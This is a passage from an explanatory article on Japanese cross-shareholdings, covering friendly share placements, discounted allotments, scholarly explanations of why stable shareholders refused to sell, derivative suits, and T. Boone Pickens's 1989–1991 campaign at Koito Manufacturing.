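Other companies copied them. Toyo Kogyo, which made Mazda cars, raised the proportion of its shares held by friendly holders from 30% at the end of 1966 to 50% in 1967 by placing shares with life insurers and banks. NGK Insulators supplied about 35% of the world trade in insulators but had a share capital of only ¥3 billion, so a foreign buyer could have afforded it easily. It placed 6 million shares with banks to reach about 56%, then found buyers for 7.9 million shares held by the rescue bodies to reach about 70%.

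The threat from inside Japan also grew. After a 1971 law set rules for public takeover bids, a series of raiders bought large stakes in other companies. Sanko Steamship, for example, bought into its rival Japan Line. According to Masuo, these raids ended without a takeover when the target's side acquired the shares and placed them with stable shareholders, as the Mitsubishi companies had done with Yowa. Toyota's own shares were well protected by then, and it began buying heavily into Hino, Daihatsu and its parts suppliers to keep others from buying them. These purchases later made Toyota the dominant shareholder that outside investors complained about.

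### New shares at a discount

A company could also create friendly votes through third-party allotments. After a 1966 change to company law, boards could make these without a shareholder vote and without first offering the new shares to existing shareholders. Besides openly private placements, a practice called *oyabike* developed, in which a company announced a new offering and the securities firm handling it allotted much of the stock to buyers friendly to management. There are no official statistics, but Franks and colleagues cite an estimate that such allotments took more than half of new offerings by 1972, at discounts of around 15%.

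The other shareholders paid for the discount. Suppose that a company has 100 shares priced at 100 each, of which friendly shareholders own 40. It issues 25 new shares at 85 and allots all of them to the friendly side. The company is then worth

10,000 + (25 × 85) = 12,125

and each of its 125 shares is worth 97. The friendly shareholders now have 65 shares, or 52% of the votes. They lose 3 on each of their 40 old shares and gain 12 on each new one, a net profit of 180. The outsiders still own 60 shares, but these are worth 180 less than before and carry 48% of the votes instead of 60%. They have lost their majority and paid 3% of their wealth to the people who took it. Had the company issued the new shares at 100, the outsiders would have lost the same votes but no money.

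Nihon Woollen allotted shares at 19.8% below the market price in 1972, and its insiders' stake rose from 24.2% in 1969 to 42.8% in 1974. Yokohama Rubber, where one foreign shareholder already held 33.4%, allotted shares at a 9.7% discount in 1973, and its insiders' stake rose from 32.4% to 44.8% between 1969 and 1974. Ajinomoto, Kawasaki Steel, Komatsu and Kubota also made such allotments. Franks and colleagues consider these four especially exposed to foreign bids because their insiders held less than a majority and their businesses were international.

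Critics attacked the practice in 1972. That December the Finance Ministry told securities firms to keep allotments to friendly parties below half of an offering, and the Tokyo Stock Exchange tightened its rules in July 1973.

Weinstein doubts that such private deals mattered much. He counts only 43 private placements among roughly 500 share issues in 1972, and calculates that placements could explain at most 5% to 10% of the rise in corporate shareholding at the start of the decade. He adds that issuing shares far below their value would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, who could have blocked the issue. But his count probably misses *oyabike*, because an offering that a securities firm steered to friendly buyers still looked like a public one. The ministry would hardly have limited *oyabike* to one half if most offerings had gone to the public.

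A rough calculation supports a position between the two views. New shares issued in 1972 added 4% to the value of the Tokyo market, and offerings of the relevant kind made up about 64% of new equity. If half of these shares went to friendly buyers, those buyers received about 1.3% of the market that year. Stock exchange figures in Masuo show that the combined share held by financial institutions and other companies rose by an average of two percentage points a year between 1962 and 1973. Discounted allotments could therefore have been important in 1972, the largest year for new issues in three decades, without explaining most of the rise over the whole period.

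### Defence, debt or government money

Morck and Nakamura think the blocks were mainly meant to prevent takeovers. In their account, the former zaibatsu companies bought stakes in each other during the 1950s, after raids such as the one on Yowa. In the 1960s, Fuji Bank, Sanwa Bank and Dai-Ichi Kangyo Bank arranged similar networks for their clients, again to protect the clients' managers.

Franks and colleagues reject this as the main explanation. They think the blocks grew largely out of companies' financial trouble, the failure of the investment trusts and the discounted share issues of the early 1970s. Their evidence for the 1950s is particularly useful because few people then worried about foreign bidders. Large Japanese companies came out of the war with debts averaging over 60% of their assets, and many creditors took shares because they could not get their money back. Insiders held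 4% of the shares in the silk maker Oumi before it ran into difficulty and exchanged debt for shares in 1955, and more than 60% afterwards. Among 30 of the largest bankruptcies between 1953 and 1965, 19 involved such exchanges, and the new shares made up on average about three quarters of the reorganised company's stock.

When the kitchen equipment maker Sun Wave reorganised after failing in 1964, nine of its eighteen large secured creditors refused to exchange their claims for shares. Two trading companies and a steelmaker took those shares instead, giving up more of their own claims in return.

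The researchers also tested their explanation statistically on their sample of 126 large companies, with slightly fewer in each test because of missing data. They estimated how far different features of a company went along with growth in its insiders' share, with other features held constant:

| Period | Feature of the company | Associated extra rise in insiders' share |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1955 | Debt 10 points higher relative to assets | About 2 points |
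| 1950–1955 | Liquidation Commission had held 10 points more of its stock | About 1.5 points |
| 1964–1969 | Rescue bodies had held 1 point more of its stock | 0.4 to 0.7 points |
| 1969–1974 | One additional new share offering | About 4 points |

The results support all three of their channels, but defence may also have played a part. The second row fits Morck and Nakamura's account of former zaibatsu companies regrouping, because the Holding Company Liquidation Commission had held those companies' stock. In one of the two tests for 1969 to 1974, insiders also gained more where foreigners owned more, as one would expect if managers feared foreign buyers, but the other test showed no clear effect. The tests for 1964 to 1969 explain only 8% and 22% of the differences between companies.

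The tests show which companies gained insiders and where the shares may have come from, but they do not measure what managers wanted. A manager afraid of a takeover still needs a source of shares. Ishida was clearly thinking about defence, and some of the shares he placed came from the failed trusts. Franks and colleagues themselves describe the rescue bodies' resales and the discounted issues as ways to guard against foreign buyers. Their case against the defence explanation is therefore strongest for the distressed companies of the 1950s and much weaker for Toyota and Nissan.

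Weinstein more directly disputes the idea that fear of foreigners drove corporations to buy more shares. Corporations already owned 55% of all shares in 1966, and he asks why managers would have felt unsafe at that level but safe at 66%. Foreigners' share of the market rose by only 0.9 percentage points while corporations bought another 11% of it. Much of the increase in corporate ownership came before the takeover law of 1971 and before the American company Bendix bid for part of a small Japanese firm, Jidosha Kiki, in 1972. Japanese shares had also returned far more than American ones, which would be unexpected if Japanese companies were badly run and likely takeover targets.

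The companies that were most worried started well below the 55% average. Insiders or stable shareholders at first held only around 30% of Toyota, Nissan and Toyo Kogyo. Raising that share from 55% to 66% is also useful, because a bidder with more than a third of the votes can block mergers and changes to the articles. The targets of 70% at Toyota and 72% or 73% at Nissan would have denied a bidder that third, with a small margin in case some shareholders proved less loyal than expected. However, neither company gave this as its reason.

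Legal limits kept foreign purchases low until 1973, so the low purchases do not show that managers had nothing to fear. While the limits lasted, the government also protected managers from foreign bidders more reliably than any shareholder could, so the absence of foreign takeovers in these years is no evidence that the blocks worked as a defence.

Weinstein explains institutions' share buying by public money and tax rules rather than fear. Households could deduct life insurance premiums from taxable income, and from 1962 company pension plans earned tax advantages only if an insurer or trust bank managed them. Both rules gave institutions more money to invest in shares. He accepts that the tax rules cannot explain the sudden rise after 1965, which he attributes largely to the rescue and to cheap loans from the Bank of Japan. Between 1964 and 1970 the banks' share purchases grew by about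 as much as their borrowing from the central bank. This suggests a link, but banks used central bank credit for many purposes, and the borrowing does not explain why carmakers asked for particular buyers.

Weinstein also argues that tax breaks for small companies encouraged manufacturers not to absorb their suppliers. But he reports that none of Toyota's direct suppliers in the mid-1990s was small enough to qualify.

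Tax rules and central bank loans help to explain how institutions could afford so many shares, and the crash explains why so many were for sale at once. Defence against takeovers remains the best explanation for Toyota's and Nissan's choice of buyers, because the companies asked for shareholders who would not sell to a bidder.

### Protection from blocks built for other reasons

Insiders held more than 60% of the shares in both Oumi and Toyota, so a bidder for either company could not have gained a majority by buying the rest, whatever the insiders' reasons for acquiring their shares.

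Oumi's creditors had taken shares in place of money they were owed, and they might have welcomed a bidder who offered a good price. They could also vote to replace the managers. A steelmaker that had bought Toyota shares to please a customer was unlikely to try that. Creditors who hold a block of shares protect managers from outsiders only as long as they prefer the present managers to the bidder's money.

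The recession of 1974 led many industrial companies to sell some of their new holdings to make up for poor profits. Financial institutions bought the shares, and the two groups' combined share of the market rose from 61.4% in fiscal 1973 to 62.0% in fiscal 1977.

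## Why friendly shareholders refused to sell

A company that owns 2% of another and turns down a 30% premium seems to be acting against its own financial interest. Usually, no contract prevented it from selling. Managers informally promised one another not to sell, mostly without writing it down, and a company that broke the promise did not risk a lawsuit. Yet friendly majorities depended on these promises. In the 27-company example, two sellers out of 26 would have been enough to end the block.

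In a 1994 essay on interlocking shareholdings, the economist Paul Sheard described the understanding in three parts. A stable shareholder held its shares as a friend of the current managers, would not sell them to a hostile buyer, and would consult or at least warn the company if it had to sell for some other reason. Taizo Ishida had asked Toyota's banks for such a warning in 1967. The promise applied however high the bid was.

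Managers also needed to know who had broken the promise. Japanese shares were paper certificates until 2009, and a seller had to hand them over. The securities firm that had arranged a friendly holding often kept the certificates, so a shareholder who wanted to sell had to ask for them back. The firm hoped to handle the company's next share issue, so it had a strong reason to report the request. The shareholder register provided a slower check, because a seller's name disappeared from it at the next record date. These checks could not stop a determined seller, but they made it hard to sell secretly and gave managers time to look for another friendly buyer.

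### What a sale would cost the shareholder

Suppose that a parts maker owns 2% of a manufacturer, a stake worth ¥2 billion. A bidder offers 30% above the market price, so the parts maker would gain ¥0.6 billion by selling. It also earns ¥0.1 billion a year from its trade with the manufacturer, over and above what it could earn from other customers. If it expects this profit to continue indefinitely and discounts it at 8% a year, the trade is worth

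0.1 / 0.08 = ¥1.25 billion

If selling the shares means losing the trade, the parts maker gives up about twice what it gains. It should refuse any premium below 1.25 / 2 = 62.5%. More generally, the lowest acceptable premium is π/(rS), where π is the yearly profit from the trade, r the discount rate and S the market value of the stake.

| Yearly profit from the trade | Value of the trade at 8% | Lowest acceptable premium |
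|---|---|---|
| ¥100 million | ¥1.25 billion | 62.5% |
| ¥75 million | ¥0.94 billion | 46.9% |
| ¥48 million | ¥0.60 billion | 30.0% |
| ¥25 million | ¥0.31 billion | 15.6% |
| None | None | Any premium will do |

If the yearly profit falls below ¥48 million, the 30% offer is worth taking. A rise in the share price also makes selling more attractive, just as a fall in trade does. If the manufacturer's shares double in price, the stake is worth ¥4 billion, and ¥100 million of yearly profit justifies refusing only premiums below 31.3%. Japanese share prices roughly tripled between the end of 1985 and the end of 1989, far outpacing any growth in trade. Yet friendly holdings were near their peak in 1990, so the risk of losing trade is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

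The calculation also assumes that the manufacturer's managers will still be there to punish the seller. If the bid succeeds, they will probably lose their jobs, and the new owner has little reason to punish a company that sold him its shares. The parts maker should therefore multiply the ¥1.25 billion by the probability that the bid fails. At a 30% premium, selling is the better choice if the parts maker thinks that probability is below 48%.

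Each friendly shareholder has to guess whether the others will sell. As long as they all expect the block of friendly shareholders to hold, nobody sells, because a seller would expect to face angry managers who are still in office. If enough shareholders expect the block to break, each has a reason to sell. A block can therefore last for decades and then fail quickly, much as a bank can fail in a run.

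Tax also discouraged sales. Many stakes dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and a company that sold one owed tax on the whole gain since then as well as on the premium. Suppose the parts maker bought its ¥2 billion stake for ¥0.2 billion and pays tax at 50%, roughly the combined corporate rate around 1990. If it sells for ¥2.6 billion, it pays ¥1.2 billion in tax and keeps ¥1.4 billion. To keep ¥2 billion, it would need a price of ¥3.8 billion, a premium of 90%. This calculation overstates the obstacle for a company that expected to sell one day, since it would owe tax on the earlier gain anyway. A company with losses to set against the gain might owe no tax, so shareholders in financial trouble were the most likely to sell.

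### What a sale would cost the managers

The parts maker's president decides whether to sell, but most of the ¥0.6 billion would go to other people. If he owns 0.01% of his company, his share of the gain is ¥60,000. If he expects to earn another ¥200 million from his position, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing it costs him ¥2 million in expected earnings, over thirty times as much.

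The manufacturer can expose the parts maker to a takeover by selling its shares in the company. This would do little direct harm to the parts maker's outside shareholders, who might even welcome a raider's offer, but it would threaten the president's job. Reciprocal holdings thus let each management team endanger the other's jobs, and Sheard explained interlocking shareholdings largely as an exchange of protection between managers. His explanation requires that managers control their companies' votes, care more about their positions than about the share price, and expect to deal with one another for years.

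Osano (1996), in *Intercorporate shareholdings and corporate control in the Japanese firm*, likewise treats the holdings as a deterrent to takeovers. In principle, such a deterrent can benefit outside shareholders too. The economist Jeremy Stein showed in 1988 that managers who fear a bid may cut investments whose value investors cannot yet see, to keep the share price up. Managers protected from takeovers don't need to do this. But friendly shareholders who never sell protect managers who invest badly as well as those who invest well.

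Mutual protection against takeovers cannot explain why every stable shareholder refused to sell. Meiji Life, the largest holder of Mitsubishi stock in 1973, was a mutual insurer, so it had no shares that a raider could buy or a Mitsubishi company could threaten to sell. The risk of losing business fits its case well, because life insurers sold companies group policies for their employees and managed their pension funds.

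The trade calculation explains less about two industrial companies in the same horizontal group, such as a brewer and a shipbuilder, which might have little to sell each other. Gerlach finds that the groups strongly shaped who lent to a company, who owned its shares and who sent it directors. The proportion of these ties within a company's own group was more than ten times the average with any other group. Trade in goods followed group lines much less closely.

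But a shareholder that broke its promise might lose the goodwill of the whole group, not just the target. If the parts maker earns ¥10 million a year from each of the 26 other companies, losing only the target's trade would cost it ¥125 million, so it should refuse any premium below 6.25%. Losing all 26 customers would cost it ¥3.25 billion and raise that threshold to 162.5%. The threat of losing them all is credible only if the other 25 would also give up a convenient supplier over a sale that did not directly affect them.

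In *The Myth of the Main Bank*, Miwa and Ramseyer (2001) doubt that the main bank system existed. But they argue that if the big banks did take turns rescuing companies, fear of ostracism should have been enough to make each bank do its part.

Some of the group's pressure was social. Managers told Gerlach that they always ordered their group's beer in public (Kirin at Mitsubishi, Asahi at Sumitomo) and drank their personal favourite only at home. In 1982 the president of Sanwa Bank described a "Drink Suntory" campaign among the Sanwa group's companies. In return, Suntory urged its employees to deposit their summer bonuses at the bank. The president called such exchanges "a true way of attaining maximum co-prosperity." This favour-trading shows that business partners kept track of who was loyal, but it did not depend on takeover defence, since Suntory was family-controlled and had no hostile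 bid to fear.

### Votes against a disloyal manager

Group companies could also use their votes to punish one another. Berglof and Perotti (1994), in *The governance structure of the Japanese financial keiretsu*, model the reciprocal holdings of shares and debt as a way for managers to discipline one another. In their model, each company holds some control rights over the others, so a coalition of managers can remove one who stops cooperating. This threat gives all of them a reason to cooperate and to watch each other.

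Berglof and Perotti's model implies that a president who broke the no-sale promise by selling to a raider could lose his own job, because the companies he let down would together hold about half the votes in his company. In Sheard's account, the block of friendly shareholders protects managers from outsiders. The two ideas are compatible, because the same shareholders can also vote out a president who offends them.

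The model assumes that managers can see when someone is not cooperating, that they can act together, and that everyone has something to lose. The last assumption fails when a company is in financial distress, since a manager who expects to lose his job soon has less reason to fear a vote. Berglof and Perotti accept that the threat is then less effective, and in their model the main bank takes charge. A company in distress is also most likely to need the cash from selling the shares it holds. The sales by industrial companies in the recession of 1974 fit this pattern.

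### Shareholdings as support for trade

Trade gives the parts maker a reason to keep its shares. The law professors Ronald Gilson and Mark Roe argued in 1993 that the shareholding also protects the trade. A supplier might spend ¥1 billion on tooling that fits only one carmaker's models and would fetch ¥0.2 billion as scrap. Once the supplier has spent the money, the carmaker can demand lower prices until the supplier earns little more than it would by scrapping the tools. A supplier that expects this will not invest. The supplier can likewise demand higher prices from the carmaker if nobody else can make the part in time.

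A contract can't anticipate every change in a model or in the cost of steel, so the two companies have to rely on each other's continued good behaviour. In Gilson and Roe's account, cross-shareholdings support this by giving each company information about the other and a say in its affairs. Friendly shareholders also prevent a takeover of either company by a buyer who has no reason to respect the old understandings. On this account, a company can refuse to sell simply to protect its own investment, without any threat of punishment.

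Ramseyer (1998), in *Cross-shareholding in the Japanese Keiretsu*, similarly concludes that carmakers apparently bought shares in their suppliers to protect investments specific to the relationship. He also suggests that banks sometimes traded in their borrowers' shares to profit from inside information. A bank that did so was not really keeping a promise never to sell, but it could trade some shares when no raider threatened the company and still side with the managers when one did.

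Gilson and Roe's account works best for vertical groups such as Toyota's, where suppliers built plants and tools for a single customer. It does much less to explain why a glassmaker would own shares in a trust bank. It also implies that a company would accept a bid from a buyer who could credibly promise to continue the relationship, whereas managers protecting their own positions would still refuse.

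*The Strategic Logic of Japanese Keiretsu, Main Banks and Cross-Shareholdings, Revisited* (Schaede, 2006) describes membership of a horizontal group as a kind of insurance. Companies borrowed heavily and kept their workers through recessions, so a sudden fall in sales could ruin them. Group shareholders protected them from the stock market, and the group's financial institutions kept lending. Other members bought their products, especially when a company was in trouble, and sometimes paid too much. A shareholder that sold its stake risked losing this protection.

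Cross-shareholdings weakened as companies came to need less insurance, as one would expect if insurance was the reason to hold them. Schaede reports that the debt of large companies fell from almost 600% of equity in the mid-1970s to less than 200% in the early 2000s, with chemical and electronics companies at around 100%. By then companies could raise money from bonds, new shares and their own profits, so a bank that held a client's shares had less lending to lose, and the client had less reason to keep the bank's shares. Companies also saw that a bank might let down even a major client when Fuji Bank announced in 1997 that it was too short of money to rescue Yamaichi Securities.

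### The objection that the groups were a fable

All these explanations depend on there being a pattern to explain. In *The Fable of the Keiretsu*, Miwa and Ramseyer (2002) argue that the groups "lacked economic substance from the start." In *The Fable of the Keiretsu, and Other Tales of Japan* (2004), they write that a commercial research institute drew up lists of group members in the 1950s to sell to Marxist economists, whose theory led them to look for "monopoly capital." They say Western scholars hoping to find distinctively Japanese institutions later adopted the lists.

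Shareholdings are better evidence of whether the lists were accurate than the lists' origin is. In an earlier, Japanese version of "The Fable of the Keiretsu", Miwa and Ramseyer (2000) report that non-financial companies owned shares in few other members of their supposed group. Banks and insurers bought shares in companies that borrowed from them, but seemed just as likely to do so when the borrower was outside the group.

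This matches part of the record, since a few financial institutions held most of the Mitsubishi companies' stakes in one another. But by 1973 the members together held about 26% of their combined stock, which is too much to dismiss.

The finding on lenders seems to contradict Gerlach, who reports that loans and shareholdings were far more common within a group than between groups. They conflict partly because they address different questions. Miwa and Ramseyer ask whether a bank was more likely to own shares in borrowers from its own group than in its other borrowers. If a bank lent mainly to its own group and was equally likely to buy shares in any borrower, most of its shares would be in group companies, as Gerlach finds, even though membership made no difference among its borrowers. But Miwa and Ramseyer also find that the lending patterns of financial institutions in the same group were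 usually uncorrelated, so that a loan from one did not make a loan from another more likely, which is harder to reconcile with a tight group.

*A Skeptic's Guide to Miwa and Ramseyer's "The Fable of the Keiretsu"*, by the lawyer Dan Puchniak, reviews the 2006 book that grew out of this work. Puchniak accepts that Miwa and Ramseyer show the usual account to be exaggerated, but he finds it odd that Marxists could have controlled a free market for economic information for almost half a century. He also objects that a flawed description of the groups does not prove they never existed, and that the book lacks the comparisons with other countries that such a claim would need. Gerlach's comparison of Japanese and American companies helps to fill that gap on shareholding.

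He also criticizes Miwa and Ramseyer for tending to conclude that Japanese companies never did something if standard economics cannot explain it. But standard economics can explain a refusal to sell. The parts maker in the example gains more from the trade than from a 30% premium, and its president wants to keep his job, so neither needs any special loyalty to turn the offer down. Ramseyer himself explained carmakers' holdings this way in a 1998 paper.

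Morck and Nakamura treat the groups as real. They describe dense networks of small shareholdings that together made up a majority of each company's shares. Managers who disliked the job insecurity of the American system built these networks, which Morck and Nakamura conclude "halted hostile takeovers completely." The absence of takeovers doesn't prove that shareholders would have refused a bidder, since a law or a lack of interested bidders could also explain it. Toyota's placements and Ishida's remarks are more relevant evidence because they show managers choosing shareholders for their loyalty and asking them for promises.

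Miwa and Ramseyer's findings cast more doubt on the idea of the group than on the idea of the friendly shareholder. If lenders bought shares in their borrowers regardless of group, a company outside the six groups could also have a friendly block, as many did. This weakens explanations that depend on the group, including punishment by all 26 companies, and favours those that depend on a bank's or supplier's direct business with the company.

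### Why the shareholder's own shareholders did not sue

When the parts maker refuses ¥0.6 billion to keep trade worth ¥1.25 billion, its shareholders have no complaint. If the trade is worth only ¥0.1 billion, the refusal costs them ¥0.5 billion and mainly benefits the president. They could try to vote him out, but the vote would fail if other group companies owned 52% of the parts maker, as in the 27-company example.

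A shareholder can avoid this obstacle by bringing a derivative suit, which is a suit against the directors on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company. Japan introduced derivative suits in 1950, and anyone who had held shares for six months could bring one, whatever the majority thought. For decades a friendly block could not even release the directors from liability, because that required every shareholder's consent. Yet shareholders brought fewer than twenty derivative suits between 1950 and 1990.

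Cost helped deter shareholders from suing, since courts could charge a filing fee that rose with the amount claimed. When shareholders of Nikko Securities sued its directors for about ¥47 billion, the district court set the fee at about ¥235 million, or 0.5%. At that rate, suing over the ¥600 million that the parts maker refused would cost ¥3 million. A shareholder with 0.1% of the company would gain only ¥0.6 million in share value from a complete win. Only someone with more than 0.5% would come out ahead, even before paying a lawyer. Shareholders of that size were often banks, insurers and business partners, which had made similar promises.

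In March 1993 the Tokyo High Court reduced the fee in the Nikko case to ¥8,200, and an amendment to the Commercial Code applied the same fee to all derivative suits from that October. In the example, a shareholder with 0.0014% of the parts maker could now recover the fee by winning. Plaintiffs still had to pay their lawyers, and a court could require security from a plaintiff who appeared to be suing in bad faith. Even so, well over a hundred suits were pending by the late 1990s. In 2000 a court in Osaka ordered eleven current and former directors of Daiwa Bank to pay a total of $775 million for failing to supervise its New York branch properly, but the parties later settled for a small fraction of that.

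The best-known lawsuits against directors concerned bribes, illegal payments and poor supervision rather than refusals to sell shares at a premium. Directors who had refused to sell could point to the trade they had protected, and courts generally gave them wide discretion over business decisions. Shareholders also rarely had a definite offer to complain about, because bidders usually did not bid if they expected friendly shareholders to refuse. Morck and Nakamura write that Japan's wartime government had condemned shareholders as selfish and unpatriotic, and that similar rhetoric later served to justify giving small shareholders no say.

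Company accounts also hid the cost of holding these shares, because they listed them at their purchase price. A stake bought for ¥0.2 billion and later worth ¥2 billion still appeared as ¥0.2 billion. According to Schaede, companies had to start reporting cross-shareholdings at market value in 2001. Shareholders could then see how much money a friendly stake tied up and how much it had lost in a bad year.

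Cheaper shareholder suits gave directors a new reason to ask what each holding earned, but they probably did less to break up friendly blocks than the banks' troubles did. Friendly holdings shrank after 1990 as banks short of capital and companies less dependent on loans sold shares in each other. From 2002, a two-thirds shareholder vote could limit directors' liability to a few years' pay, provided that the directors had acted in good faith and without gross negligence. A large enough friendly block could pass that resolution without any outside votes.

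## T. Boone Pickens at Koito Manufacturing, 1989 to 1991

In March 1989 the Texas oilman T. Boone Pickens became the largest shareholder of Koito Manufacturing, a Japanese maker of car headlamps that sold about half of its output to Toyota. He had previously bought large stakes in Gulf, Phillips Petroleum and Unocal and made big profits when he sold them. He said that at Koito he was a long-term investor who wanted to help run the company, and he tried for two years to get onto its board.

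Pickens's firm, Boone Co., bought 32.4 million shares, or 20.2% of Koito, from Kitaro Watanabe, a Tokyo car importer and property speculator. By September 1989 it had added about 10 million more, raising its stake to 26.4%. Pickens could not buy most of the other shares. In the Los Angeles Times' *Close-Knit Japanese Firms Frown on Takeovers*, a Koito spokesman said that institutions, banks and companies close to Koito or Toyota owned 62%, and that "we can rely on them."

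| Shareholder | Share of Koito's stock | Directors on the board of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Boone Co. (Pickens) | 20.2%, later 26.4% | None |
| Toyota | 19% | Three former employees |
| Matsushita Electric | About 5% | One |
| Other friendly holders | About 38% | Not given |
| Everyone else | About 18%, later about 12% | Not given |

The last two rows assume that the 62% included Toyota and Matsushita and stayed the same. The Los Angeles Times' *Pickens Girds for Showdown With Japanese Company* credits Toyota with three board seats, but Koito said the three directors had retired from Toyota before joining its board and were "pure Koito men." Koito counted only one outsider, the director from Matsushita, an electronics company that had shared technology with Koito for about thirty years.

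At first Koito refused to enter Boone Co. in its shareholder register and asked the Finance Ministry to check the firm's filings. It relented in April, when Pickens came to Tokyo. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pickens Denies Deal in Japan Is a Hostile Move*, a Koito vice-president said he hoped Boone Co. would become a "stable shareholder." Pickens asked for three board seats, and Koito refused.

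### Requests and refusals

Koito's managers had different legal grounds for refusing each of Pickens's requests. *Shareholders' Rights in Japan* (Recio 1992), a law review article about the dispute, sets out the rules.

| Request | What Pickens needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three board seats, later four | A majority of the votes | Defeated in 1989 and 1990 |
| A hearing on dividends at a board meeting | The board's consent | Refused in November 1989 |
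| A higher dividend | A majority of the votes | Defeated in 1990 |
| A clause against greenmail in the articles | Two thirds of the votes | Defeated in 1990 |
| Koito's tax returns | A right to inspect them | Tokyo District Court ruled in June 1989 that he had none |
| Unpublished accounts, including dealings with Toyota | More than 10% of the shares and a proper purpose | Pickens dropped his suit in 1991 |

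A large stake did not give a shareholder the right to a board seat. *Koito Refuses to Give Pickens Board Seat Despite Increased Stake*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes a Koito spokesman as saying "there is no such law" when Pickens announced his second purchase. When each director is elected by a separate majority vote, holders of 62% of the shares can choose all 20 directors.

Cumulative voting would have changed the result. Under that system each share carries as many votes as there are seats, and a shareholder can give all of them to a few candidates. With 20 seats to fill, a holder with a fraction x of the votes can be sure of s seats if

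x > s/21

Under cumulative voting, 20.2% of the votes would win four seats and 26.4% would win five, but Japanese companies could opt out of it. Most American states also left the choice to the company, as Recio points out, so Pickens could have met the same obstacle in the United States.

A Koito official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Koito Snubs Pickens* (1989) that the company rejected Pickens's request for a hearing because board meetings were closed to all shareholders, Japanese or foreign.

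Pickens had a stronger claim to the records, because Japanese law let anyone with more than 10% of a company inspect its books. The court ruled that this right did not cover tax returns. In January 1990 he sued again, this time for the accounts. Managers could refuse an inspection if it would hinder the business or harm the shareholders' common interest, or if the shareholder had an improper purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Japanese Firm Accuses Pickens of 'Greenmail'* (1990) reports that Koito's lawyers called his demand part of a greenmail scheme. Pickens withdrew the suit in July 1991, before the court ruled on that defence.

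Pickens's motives therefore mattered more to his request for Koito's records than to his bid for board seats. Friendly shareholders could vote against him for any reason, but Koito could keep its accounts closed only for a reason that a court would accept.

### Why 26% was not a veto

Pickens needed more than a third of the votes to block mergers and changes to the articles of incorporation. Boone Co. had 42.4 million of Koito's 160.4 million shares, about 11.1 million short of a third. Shareholders friendly to Koito held all but about 20 million of the rest, so he would have had to buy more than half of those 20 million.

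Turnout made the gap smaller in practice. On the eve of the 1990 meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Koito Says Pickens Will Lose Bid for Board Seats*, management had proxies (written authority to vote someone else's shares) for 61.1%. Pickens had collected proxies for about 1.4% on top of his own stake. If nobody else voted, his side cast

27.8 / (61.1 + 27.8) = 31.3%

of the votes. Supporters with another 2.8% of the shares would have taken him past a third.

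But Pickens wanted to make changes, and a veto could only block them. It might have been more useful to an investor seeking a payoff, who could have threatened to obstruct the company until Toyota bought him out. Analysts quoted when Pickens first appeared thought this was his only remaining option.

Toyota needed other shareholders' support to outvote Pickens, though he often complained that it had control with 19% while he had none with 26%. Toyota and Matsushita together held about 24%, less than he did, so they also needed the 38% held by other friendly shareholders. Toyota also bought half of what Koito made. Even without any shares, it could have hurt the company badly by ordering its headlamps elsewhere, whereas Pickens could only sell his stock.

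### The meetings of 1989 and 1990

Pickens attended his first Koito shareholders' meeting on 29 June 1989, along with about 200 other people. He had owned his shares for three months, and the law required six before a shareholder could submit a formal proposal, but the meeting voted on his motion for three board seats anyway. According to a wire report in the Los Angeles Times, *Denied Seat, Pickens Asks If It's Because He's 'Not Japanese'*, his was the only hand raised in favour.

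The meeting lasted three and a quarter hours, partly because five sokaiya spoke. The Los Angeles Times' *Pickens, Rejected by Koito Directors, Blasts 'Japan Inc.'* (1989) describes them scolding the managers over low dividends and employees who failed to say "good morning" to arriving shareholders. The sokaiya broadly took Pickens's side but voted against him. Koito's officers avoided several of his questions about the business, but the company's president, Takao Matsuura, admitted afterwards that the questions had been appropriate.

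Pickens campaigned before the next meeting, buying newspaper advertisements and sending a videotape to more than 4,000 shareholders. Each side reportedly spent over $1.5 million. On 28 June 1990 he attended with some 50 other American shareholders and lost every vote. Hecklers told them to go home and to remember Pearl Harbor, and one asked a woman in the group whether she was a stripper. Pickens said the chairman had let the meeting get so far out of control that the Americans could not present their proposals, and the group then walked out.

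Koito's representatives said that the meeting had followed a procedure agreed with Pickens's lawyers, and that the hecklers had shouted equally ugly remarks at Matsuura. They also blamed Watanabe for the sokaiya's presence. A Tokyo newsletter had reported in 1989 that he put 1,000 Koito shares in the name of each of fifteen sokaiya and rightists. Whoever sent the sokaiya, they did not decide the result, because management had 61.1% of the votes before the meeting began.

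Pickens claimed that more than 57% of Koito's small independent shareholders had sent him their proxies. This seems inconsistent with a total of 1.4%, since investors outside both camps owned about 12% of the company. He may have been counting only the people who replied. Even if everyone in that 12% had backed him, he would have lost the election of directors by about 62% to 38%.

### Watanabe's money

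Koito had good reasons to suspect greenmail. Watanabe had asked the company twice in 1988 to take back his shares at a premium, and it had refused. According to Japanese press reports, Toyota had also experienced greenmail several years earlier, when a group of speculators forced it to buy back a block of shares in Toyoda Automatic Loom Works.

The sale to Pickens was also odd. He reportedly paid ¥3,375 a share, about a third less than the market price of ¥5,100 on 30 March 1989. Watanabe may have needed a discount to sell so many shares at once, since selling them on the exchange would have made the market price collapse. But a low price would also make sense if he planned to take the shares back later.

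Nor did the shares look like a good long-term investment. Koito had earned about $55 million on sales of $803 million in the year to March 1988. Boone Co.'s 20.2% of that profit was $11.1 million, or 1.3% of the $840 million it had paid, so even if Koito had paid out everything it earned, the dividends would hardly have covered the interest on a loan. For a return of 5%, Koito would have had to earn

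(0.05 × 840) / 0.202 = $208 million

a year, nearly four times as much. Pickens thought that Toyota paid too little for its headlamps. To find the extra $153 million from Toyota alone, on purchases of about $400 million, Koito would have had to raise its prices by 38%, before tax. Many buyers of Japanese shares in 1989 accepted tiny dividends because they expected prices to keep rising, so the figures don't prove bad faith. They do suggest that he was counting on selling the shares to someone for more than he had paid.

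In September 1989, Koito asked Pickens to disclose any agreement with Watanabe, including an option to sell the shares back. Pickens called the letter a joke, and the law did not oblige him to answer. From 1 December 1990, a new rule required anyone with 5% or more of a listed company to report the purpose of the holding and any agreements affecting it. Within days his lawyer revealed that one of Watanabe's companies had financed the whole 26.4% stake, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pickens Tells Who Financed Koito Stake* (1990) reports. The lawyer would not give the terms. Japan had introduced the rule partly because American negotiators wanted Japanese companies to be more open.

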